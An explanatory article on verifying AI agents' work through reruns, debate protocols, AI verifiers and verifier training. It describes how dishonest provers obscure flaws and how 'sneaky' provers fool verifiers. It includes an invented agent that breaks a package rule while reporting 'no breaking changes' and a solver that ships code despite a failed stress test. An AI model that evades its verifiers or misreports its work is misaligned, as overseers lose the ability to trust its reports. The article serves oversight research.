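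EigenAI makes a model's answers exactly repeatable by fixing the software version, the type of GPU and the seed for random choices. Across 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs, every result matched, and the answers took 1.8% longer. Results from an A100 never matched those from an H100, so verifiers must use the same type of GPU as the solver. Alves and colleagues also found that faulty memory could change a result, so they now require memory that corrects its own errors to keep honest solvers from losing their bonds because of a bad chip.

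In a light audit, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun an answer. This uses few enough resources to do regularly, and the risk of an audit may deter cheating even though the audit carries no penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns the answer inside secure hardware, which protects the customer's data, and votes on whether the result matches the original.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud. But a committee vote decides the outcome. The solver's answer stands if at least two-thirds of the committee confirm it, and otherwise the solver loses its bond. So if 60% of the committee confirmed an honest answer and 40% lied, the solver would lose its bond, and the committee's identical majority answer would replace the solver's. The design assumes that honest participants control at least two-thirds of the money at stake. If that assumption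 fails and a false result wins, participants can abandon that version of the blockchain and continue with a corrected one.

VeriLLM's verifiers can check an answer faster than a language model can produce it. The model generates tokens, or word fragments, one at a time, but verifiers already have the complete answer and can process all its tokens at once. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1% as much computing time as producing the answer. In one test, checking took 33 milliseconds and producing the answer took 1,278, which is closer to 3%. Each additional verifier adds to the total computing time.

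To show that they did the work, VeriLLM's verifiers commit to their results before learning which parts they will have to reveal:

1. The solver saves the model's hidden states, the intermediate values from which it calculates each token, and publishes Merkle roots for them.
2. The verifiers recalculate the hidden states and publish roots of their own. They receive the solver's values for comparison only after this.
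3. A random draw selects some of the values.
4. The verifiers reveal their selected values with Merkle proofs, and a smart contract compares them with the solver's.

If a fraction α of a verifier's values are wrong and any bad value causes a check to fail, the verifier passes n checks with probability (1 − α)^n. When 10% of the values are wrong, 44 checks reduce the chance of passing to about 1%. When 1% are wrong, this takes 459 checks. Widespread fabrication is therefore much easier to expose than an isolated error, as with Zhao and colleagues' spot checks on training. A search like Verde's can find a single wrong operation, but only if another solver has rerun the job.

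VeriLLM allows for rounding differences, so its tolerance must separate honest variation from cheating. Wang and colleagues ran the same model on an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090, and 1,240 of 3,584 hidden values matched exactly. When the solver used a compressed version of the model, a likely way to save money, only 29 matched exactly, and most of the other values differed by more than they had between the two honest runs.

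A solver whose answer the verifiers reject can ask a larger committee to check it again. If the new committee accepts the answer, the verifiers who rejected it lose money. Wang and colleagues argue that one such appeal is enough if most verifiers in the network are honest, even when dishonest ones happen to dominate the first committee. However, the appeal helps only solvers. If a dishonest committee approves a wrong answer, an honest verifier has to produce a cryptographic proof of the error. According to the same paper, such proofs often take hours, which makes them a weak safeguard for everyday use.

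### Comparing models without seeing inside them

These methods require the referee to know the program, but a delegator may have to judge a model when it can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, shows how two competing experts, at least one of them honest, can help a delegator choose the more accurate of two such models.

Suppose A must choose between two fraud-detection models for the company's payments. Each payment has 20 yes-or-no features, so there are about a million possible inputs. A can easily query either model, but finding out whether a payment was fraudulent takes an expensive investigation.

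Only the payments on which the models disagree matter for the choice, and these may be very rare. A therefore asks one expert how many there are. If the count is false, A can find the error with the same search as before, but through inputs rather than steps. Suppose the expert says 1,000, with 600 in one half of the possible inputs and 400 in the other, when the true figures are 500 and 400. The other expert points to the half with the false count. The first expert must then split the 600 between two smaller halves, and at least one of those counts must also be false. After 20 rounds, a single input remains and A queries both models on it.

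Once A can rely on these counts, it can use them to draw a random sample of disagreements. The experts report which payments in the sample were fraudulent. If their reports differ, A investigates one disputed payment and trusts the expert who was right about it. A then chooses the model with fewer errors in the sample.

A therefore needs at most one investigation. With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. A can make ε as small as it likes by using a larger sample. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong about 1 payment in 100,000, the chosen model is wrong about at most 1.1 in 100,000. Canetti and colleagues show that with only one expert, A would have to investigate almost every possible payment to get a comparable guarantee.

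The experts may have to run the models on every possible input, and each extra feature doubles the number of inputs. With 50 features, there are about a quadrillion. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this exponential growth if the experts can only query the models. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, even seeing the models' code wouldn't help. Canetti and colleagues do describe an efficient version for models that depend on only a few known features.

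### What a rerun cannot settle

A could use exact reruns to confirm that B's code passed C's tests, but only if the tests behaved the same way each time. Tests that contact the card processor might not, because its response could be late or different. Someone would have to record the responses and replay them in the rerun. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of this kind to EigenAI, which doesn't yet cover agents that use outside tools.

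Like a cryptographic proof, even a perfect rerun would show only that the code passed C's tests, which miss the double refund.

The same limit applies when an AI verifier decides disputes, a use that Alves and colleagues suggest for their system. Suppose the verifier that wrongly ruled for B had run on EigenAI. A rerun could prove that the verifier used the agreed model and that nobody had altered its answer, but it would also reproduce the mistaken assumption that the card processor discards every repeated request.

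## Settling disputes over work that cannot be rerun exactly

In the dispute over last month's total, B and D had run the same program, so a referee could search for the first step at which their results differed. Most agent work has no agreed sequence of steps to search, so disputes over it have to be about claims. Two agents who research a market, design a database or migrate a payments library will make different choices in a different order, and both may do the job well.

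Debate is a method for narrowing such a dispute. The solver supports its result with several smaller claims, and the challenger picks the weakest. The two then argue about that claim alone, dividing it again if necessary, until the disagreement is small enough for a judge to settle. (The judge does the job of a verifier in a challenge game. In most of the theory the judge is a person.) B and D could argue about the double refund like this:

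1. B claims that the migration is sound because charges, refunds and reports all work. D disputes the refunds.
2. B claims that ordinary refunds, rejected refunds and timed-out refunds each work. D disputes the timed-out ones.
3. B argues that sending a request again does no harm, because the card processor discards duplicates. D replies that B's code gives each request a new reference number, so the processor doesn't recognise the repeats.
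4. The judge reads one paragraph of the processor's documentation and one line of B's code.

The challenge game needed a second challenger, G, to answer B's argument about duplicates, but in a debate D can answer it before anyone makes a ruling.

### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two agents see the same question, give their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss.

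"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had instead changed her answer to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debate can therefore be short even when a full account of the question would be enormous, since the judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination.

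The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting, but they offer some theoretical support. If a solver submits only an answer with evidence, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose correct answers have short, checkable proofs. Replies and counter-replies let the judge settle more questions, up to all of PSPACE with enough rounds of perfect play, as in the refereed games of Feige and colleagues.

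The judge also needs facts that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. D's log of the duplicate refund would be weak evidence if D could have forged it, so the judge should be able to repeat the simulated timeout.

### Keeping honesty affordable

Perfect play in a debate can take far more computing than any real agent has. An honest debater might know the right answer but lack the computing power to defend it, while a liar needs less. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computing than the task requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

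In the simplest case, if checking an answer thoroughly takes T steps and an amount of memory S, the debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T and the judge's computing time in proportion to S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant. For a check with a million steps, log T is about 20, so the debaters do roughly 20 times the work of the check, ignoring constant factors. The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. A human would have to look at only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

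The debaters must be able to write out their full reasoning in a form that people could check line by line if they had the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that a coding agent would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Documenting a large migration this way might take longer than writing the code.

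The 2023 paper also describes how to use debate after training, when no human is available to judge. The user accepts one model's answer unless the opposing model points out a flaw. This is close to a challenge game without bonds, and it has the same weakness, because a flawed answer is accepted if the opposing model doesn't check it.

### When the challenger cannot find the flaw

Writing out the whole argument avoids the obfuscated arguments problem, a serious weakness of debates that divide claims as they go. In these debates, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can tell which part is false.

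Suppose the solver claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The solver divides the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the challenger can identify it only by finding the factor. That is easy for 8,051, which is 83 × 97, but there is no publicly known fast method for doing it on an ordinary computer when the number is hundreds of digits long.

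The challenger could guess which range contains the false claim, but the solver can divide the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, a challenger who guessed each time would have a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the right range every time.

Something similar could happen with the migration. Suppose refunds have risen by 3% since the change, although customers are returning no more goods than before. D can be fairly sure that something is wrong without knowing which of several hundred functions is responsible. B can list the functions and claim that each one is correct. If D has to pick one to dispute, D will probably pick a correct one and lose.

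Obfuscated arguments have arisen in practice without anyone planning them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work from 2020 by the researcher Beth Barnes in which this happened when people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the 2025 protocol, the solver becomes a "prover", who must defend a claim. The challenger becomes an "estimator", who only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

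1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The prover scores more points at this stage if the estimator agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, and the prover predicted the direction of the change, the prover scores points at the estimator's expense.
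4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can give the prover's answer a probability near zero and each of the ten sub-claims a probability of 90%, assuming that exactly one is false. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. But it can't find the factor either, so it will probably choose a range that doesn't contain one, where 90% was only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by about one point. The prover gains very little, so the estimator wins without finding the factor.

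A dishonest estimator could try to defeat a true claim by giving low probabilities to everything. An honest prover then follows the estimate furthest from the truth. Eventually the estimator must either change its estimates, which earns the prover points, or have them judged by a human. The points at stake grow with each round, so the prover's final gain outweighs its earlier losses.

This works only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing. Stable arguments have a low ρ. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Reversing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

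By the same definition, ρ is 10 for a conclusion that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true. If each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%. Software often resembles this case, since one bad function can spoil a migration. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent supply enough overlapping tests that no single test decides the outcome. They also suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software, because a proof depends on every step.

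Stability also affects how long training takes. With ten sub-claims per round and six rounds, a challenger that guesses would expose a hidden flaw about once in a million debates. The new protocol needs on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates to give a useful training signal if ρ is 4, but it loses this advantage if ρ is 10.

The proof shows that an estimator can compete with the prover using comparable computing power, but only up to a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good one exists but doesn't give a practical way to build it. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

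A challenge game faces two further difficulties. First, if the only correct argument is unstable, the honest prover loses under the protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, but B would lose $500 for correct work. Second, the guarantee holds on average over many debates. That is fine for training, where occasional wrong rewards matter less, but B's bond depends on a single dispute.

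### Experiments with debate

The theory is much more developed than the experiments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince a classifier (a program that sorts images) of which handwritten digit an image showed. The classifier could see only the few pixels the agents revealed. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. Competition evidently helped select informative evidence. But the agents could not lie about a pixel, whereas most of what B and D say about a migration is open to dispute.

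*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) moved to free-form arguments between people. The judges had limited access to the source text, and the debaters could quote from it and respond to the judges. Judges gave probabilities instead of naming a winner, so they could express low confidence when a debate was confusing. Shi and Joo's verifier must rule for one side. If verifiers in challenge games gave probabilities too, one who was only 55% sure could send the case to a higher authority without waiting for someone to pay for an appeal.

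More recent experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in the 2023 and 2024 results, which come from standard question sets. They haven't tested their own protocol on language models, and they leave open how to adapt it for training. There is still little evidence about whether debate would settle a dispute over a long piece of agent work.

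### Checking claims against the files

An AI verifier can inspect the files itself, as well as hear arguments as a debate judge does. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on office work from five benchmarks, including financial models, legal memos and software repairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task ten times. Each model then verified its own attempts, with access to the task's files but not the marking scheme.

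An initial analysis covered 1,692 claims from Opus's attempts at banking, legal and consulting tasks. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of these claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. By these figures, about 43% of a majority vote's mistakes would be on claims where all ten attempts agreed, so a procedure that checks claims only when attempts disagree would miss those mistakes.

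VeriHarness therefore investigates both where the attempts disagree and where they agree, using separate contexts so that neither investigation has access to the other's notes. The first compares conflicting claims with the source files. The second looks for evidence against the claims that every attempt shares, and for requirements that every attempt overlooked. The same model, in a fresh context, then reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and lists corrections.

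In Zhang and colleagues' example, the task is to report a company's annual revenue. Two attempts give 100 million from a draft report, a third gives 120 million from the final report, and all three give the figure in dollars. Investigating where the attempts disagree shows that the final report replaced the draft, and investigating where they agree shows that the currency should be euros. A majority vote would have chosen 100 million dollars instead of 120 million euros.

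The table shows average scores across the five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with file access but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the official grades | 62.7 | 63.1 |

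About half of the improvement in choosing came from access to the files, and the rest came from the procedure. The verifier still achieved less than a third of the gain possible from a perfect choice. Investigating agreements and disagreements separately helped a little. When Opus did both in one context, its final score fell from 56.1 to 55.3. It scored 54.3 when it investigated only disagreements and 52.6 when it investigated only agreements.

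The verifier still had trouble catching mistakes that all ten attempts shared. In the consulting, banking and legal tasks, it never overturned a claim that all ten got right, but it upheld many that all ten got wrong. In about 70% of these wrongly upheld claims, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, and the mistake came later. A verifier could make the same error with the double refund by confirming that B's code notices the timeout without checking what happens to the second request.

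Written checklists helped the verifier know where to look. Without them, Opus's final score was 53.8. Zhang and colleagues also let Opus rewrite its checklists after seeing which of its practice results were wrong. In separate runs on two benchmarks, Opus added the same warning that a recalculation matching the other attempts doesn't confirm the answer.

Choosing among ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus, and making corrections roughly tripled the cost. These amounts are small compared with a $500 bond, but they exclude the cost of producing the attempts. A challenge game normally has only one result, so a verifier would have no alternatives to compare it with unless someone paid for them.

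### Certificates for finished work

A verifier that has only one result can be misled by the solver's account of it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by dividing verification among six model roles. One role lists the claims in the solver's work. Another writes the acceptance criteria from the task instructions without seeing that work, so the solver can't reduce the task to passing the supplied tests. For the migration, this role would write its criteria from A's request that refunds work as before, without seeing B's report that every test passed.

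A critic then tests the criteria by looking for a situation that would satisfy every check even though the task had failed, and for checks that would reject correct work. The remaining roles propose the checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, and a check that crashes never counts in the solver's favour. The output is a certificate that lists each claim with its checks and evidence. A challenger could dispute a single line of it, which would be much easier than disputing a numerical score such as 0.87.

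Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The verifier ranked five runs for each of 89 tasks and put a successful run first on 80 tasks. An existing method that scores runs from their transcripts did so on 74 tasks with the same model, and on about 78 in its best published configuration. For most tasks the ranking made no difference, because all five runs had succeeded or all had failed. On the other 36 tasks, the verifier put a successful run first on 30, compared with 24 for the existing method with the same model and about 28 in its best configuration.

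The lead over the best published result is small, and the scoring rule may account for some of it. A task counted as a success if a successful run tied for first place. The certificates have only a few verdict levels, so ties are likely, and a person who had to choose among tied runs would sometimes choose a failed one.

Sun and colleagues found three causes for the six tasks that the verifier got wrong:

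- In two, it approved failed work after checking it against something the solver had produced. In one of these, it compared the recovered contents of a database with the solver's own repaired copy.
- In two, it read an instruction too literally. One task named three software libraries, and the verifier rejected a correct solution for also loading a standard component of the Python language.
- In two, it couldn't run the decisive check. For instance, one check needed an image-processing model that wasn't available.

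A stronger model redid some of the faulty checks. It corrected mistakes about where to find evidence but still made the first two kinds of error.

The system did catch a failure that the benchmark had missed. One solver had written a fast routine for a calculation on small matrices, and it got full marks on the benchmark, which checked accuracy on only one random matrix of each size. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which the routine broke the accuracy condition stated in the task. The solver's own stress test had shown a failure of the same kind, but the solver delivered the routine anyway. C's test suite had a gap like the benchmark's, and a similar search might well have found the missing timeout.

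A typical run took about three minutes and cost $0.02, but producing its certificate took tens of minutes. Checking every result this way would make little sense, but the delay might be acceptable once a dispute has begun. Sun and colleagues also had the verifier report problems to an agent while it was still working. The agent then solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 cybersecurity tasks instead of 37. However, they ran each task only once with the verifier and once without, and the verifier made the work take about ten times as long.

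### The altered dossiers

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, got a much worse result from AI verifiers. In their system, EvidenceNet, several agents configure a computer network, each in charge of one router. Trusted software collects observations from the routers into a dossier and checks it against fixed rules. A model then reads the dossier and judges whether it shows the job is complete. The software accepts the job only if the dossier passes both checks.

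To test the model's contribution, they took six sound dossiers and made four altered versions of each. Each altered dossier contained one of these defects:

- an outdated snapshot of the network;
- output from a command that the dossier didn't declare;
- an observation that a later one contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router.

The existing rules didn't cover any of these defects, so only the model could catch them. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged every dossier three times. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time, along with the six sound ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted the six sound dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

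The comparison favors the rules because Zhang and colleagues wrote the checker for exactly these four defects, all of which were visible in the dossier. They note that it can't interpret network evidence in general, and it would probably miss a fifth kind of defect. The altered dossiers also came from only six situations, and both models were small. The result is therefore little evidence of how a stronger model would do, or how either model would do if told to look for stale or contradictory evidence.

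It does suggest that a designer who can describe a defect precisely should write a rule for it. Another of their experiments supports this. They gave the system 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped or were out of date. The fixed rules rejected all 27, while a method that considered only the contents accepted them all. For the migration, a rule could require every refund request to keep its reference number when the code resends it. But someone would have to think of the rule first, and D's challenge might prompt them to.

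Each model made the same decision all three times, so appealing a disputed dossier to the same model would not have changed the outcome.

### Declaring what a verdict rests on

If verifiers are this easy to satisfy, it helps to know what evidence they relied on. In an invented example from *RAILS*, a company offers a coding agent $1,500 to fix a bug that charges customers twice. The agent deposits $500 and agrees not to add outside software packages without permission. It fixes the bug but adds a package anyway, then reports, "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Six verifiers examine the work, and each must declare the evidence behind its verdict.

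| Verifier | Verdict | Declared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on which files may change | Pass | Code changes |
| Rule on outside packages | Fail | Code changes and package list |
| Check of test results | Pass | Test log and security scan |
| Language model | Pass | Code changes, bug description and the agent's report |
| Rule on the agent's authority | Pass | Code changes |
| Human reviewer | Pass | Code changes |

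*RAILS* grades evidence by its source. The lowest grade is an agent's unsupported report, followed by a statement the agent has signed, then witnesses' signed statements and receipts from outside systems, then records attested by secure hardware, and finally formal proofs. A verdict is only as strong as the weakest evidence it relies on. The contract in this case requires hardware-attested records before any fee is paid. The language model based its vote on the agent's report, so the vote does not count. The company pays $1,300, keeps $200 to cover the cost of removing the package, and holds the deposit until the appeal period ends.

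The declaration makes the language model's mistake harmless, but the rule on outside packages catches the breach. *RAILS* usually uses a weighted majority vote, in which four passes would normally outvote one fail. The scenario seems to rely on the unstated assumption that one clear breach of a rule is enough to override the passes.

Strong evidence also does not guarantee a sound verdict. The human reviewer overlooked the new package, but the reviewer's vote counts in full because the code changes are high-grade evidence. The scheme also depends on verifiers declaring their evidence honestly. If the language model had left the agent's report off its list, the model's vote would have counted too. *RAILS* proposes audits and rotating verifiers to discourage dishonest declarations.

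The weakest-evidence rule can even penalise a verifier for using more evidence. *RAILS* ranks witness statements and receipts neither above nor below each other, and it gives a verifier that relies on both the next grade down, which is that of a statement signed by the agent. If a contract required a witness statement, a verifier that relied on the statement alone would get a vote, but one that also relied on a receipt would not.

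This kind of declaration might not have exposed the mistake about the double refund, because the first verifier relied on a general belief about card processors, and under *RAILS*, verifiers are asked to list only submitted evidence. A stricter rule could require a source for every factual assumption. The verifier would then have had to cite the processor's documentation or admit that it hadn't read it, and G could have found the mistake by reading one page.

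## Training verifiers with penalties for wrong verdicts

The first verifier in the refund dispute wrongly assumed that card processors discard every repeated request. The threat of losing a $300 bond may not change how an AI model reasons, but its developers could instead penalise bad rulings during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A penalty is a lower reward, so it doesn't require a deposit or a model that cares about losing money. However, someone must decide which of thousands of practice rulings deserve the penalty.

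### Penalising invented faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs this way. The verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. It therefore does a checker's job as well as a verifier's.

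For training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from maths contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of them. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward for its verdict is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves a loophole. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with faults that don't exist, and still collect the full reward. Mathematicians therefore graded a set of the verifier's analyses too, and Shao and colleagues used the grades to train a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. It checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. The first verifier's reward then became

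R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the second verifier's grade. The reward multiplies the terms, so a correct verdict based entirely on invented faults now receives no reward.

With this change, the average quality of the analyses, as graded by the second verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. However, training had rewarded the first verifier for earning high grades from the second, so some of the improvement could reflect analyses that were more persuasive but no more accurate. New grades from mathematicians would be stronger evidence of quality.

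The second verifier also does little about faults that the first one misses. When the first verifier misses a fault, it loses reward mainly because the experts' score shows that something is wrong with the proof.

### Using the verifier to train a prover

The verifier's scores then became the reward for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked the prover to assess its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

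R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z depends on how close the prover's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the faults it admits are real. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover describes its faults accurately, and nothing if the prover calls it complete.

This makes honesty the better strategy only if the verifier catches flaws often enough. Suppose the prover has identified its proof as worthless. If the verifier overlooks the flaw, calling the proof complete earns 1 and admitting the flaw earns 0.76. Calling it complete therefore earns more on average whenever the verifier overlooks such flaws more than half the time.

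As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find, so the team automated the marking. The verifier writes several analyses of each new proof, and several second-level checks of each analysis vote on whether the faults it reports are real. If the checks confirm enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no faults, the proof counts as correct. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof enters the training data labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to approve it.

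The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, using many attempts and repeated revision. The best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed the proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the verifier's verdicts. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the second verifier contributed.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Other work suggests that the loophole matters in practice. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 machine-written proofs that experts had annotated. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when only rejections with sound reasons counted. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

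They also trained a verifier. It rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when it was rewarded only for its verdict, and 72.1% when its reasons counted too. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to fewer than five of them. The second-level check was also unusually easy, because the model that graded the reasons could compare them with the experts' notes, which a second verifier in a challenge game does not have.

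The mix of training cases had a larger effect. Adding more expert-marked proofs, most of them flawed, led the verifier to accept only 56.8% of valid proofs. Adding repaired, correct proofs raised this to 81.4%. A verifier for software disputes could develop a similar bias toward challengers if they were right in most of its training disputes.

Multiplying the rewards can also slow learning. In DeepSeek's formula, a verifier that gets the verdict completely wrong receives no credit for any real fault it found. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in verifiers that judge whether an image matches its description. It proves that multiplying the rewards at least halves the signal-to-noise ratio of what a verifier learns about locating faults if its verdicts are right half the time. Using separate examples to train verdicts and fault location raised one model's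 benchmark score slightly, from 0.671 to 0.680.

Their other idea is more useful for a challenge game. The verifier draws a box around the faulty part of the image, and a formula calculates its reward from how well that box overlaps the correct one. This worked as well as having another model grade a written explanation, and calculating the reward was about a thousand times faster. Persuasive wording can't raise the score, but the method requires knowing the correct box. For the payments migration, a verifier could similarly name the faulty line of code or supply a test that fails.

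### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

A second verifier is most useful if its job is easier than the first one's. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the more ambitious claim that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer, judging a critique of a critique is easier still, and so on.

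In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from five Chinese exams. Some answered directly. Others wrote critiques, which meant looking at two earlier answers and giving their own verdict. A third group saw two of those critiques as well as the answers before giving a verdict. On the maths questions, accuracy was 66.3% for direct answers, 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques, and 93.8% for a third level of critique.

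But each level also uses the work of more people, so Wen and colleagues compared each level with a majority vote that took the same total effort. A critique of critiques scored zero to four percentage points higher than a vote among ordinary critiques (at most about three questions out of 64). The third level, which they tried on only two exams, added roughly another three or four points.

They then had people judge the work of two AI models on questions that the models answered better than the people did. The table shows the percentage of questions that people got right.

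| Exam and model | Answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Seeing the AI's answers helped a great deal. Seeing its critiques usually helped a little more, but adding the third level reduced accuracy in three of the four cases. If these exams also had 64 questions each, those drops were only one to three questions, which is too few to show that a third level does harm but still weakens the claim that judging keeps getting easier.

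AI models gained even less from critiquing themselves. Over full question sets, they mostly struggled to improve on their first answers. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-14B often got wrong, its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one level of critique and to 35.9% with three. When it saw one right and one wrong answer, it reached the right one 55.5% of the time, little better than chance. When both were wrong, it recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time. These are small models from 2024 with no special training as critics, so current models may do better. But a higher level of review can't help much if its judge can't tell which of the two answers under review is right.

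### Prover-verifier games

An earlier approach trains the verifier against an opponent instead of adding a second verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had one large model solve school maths problems in two roles. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions as the "helpful" prover and with wrong ones as the "sneaky" prover. Each new verifier was then trained on solutions from all the earlier provers and penalised for ranking a wrong solution above a correct one.

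Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find mistakes that the verifier would accept. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution also got better at judging the helpful prover's work. In contrast, training a prover only to get the right answer eventually made its solutions almost unreadable.

A verifier with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings might also explain that failure.

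The earlier method made solutions more readable but less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for a prover trained only to be correct. They propose training a solver for accuracy first, then training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. In their experiment, the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

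Both methods rely on problems with known answers. The verifier learns whether its verdict was right, but nobody grades its reasons.

### Training challengers alongside solvers

*RLAC* (2025) describes a training method that closely resembles a challenge game. A solver writes a short biography or a program, and a challenger names one likely error in it. An outside check, such as looking up the fact or running a test, then decides whether the error is real. The challenger earns 1 if it is, and the solver earns 1 if it isn't. In the refund case, D could propose a simulated timeout and a program could run it.

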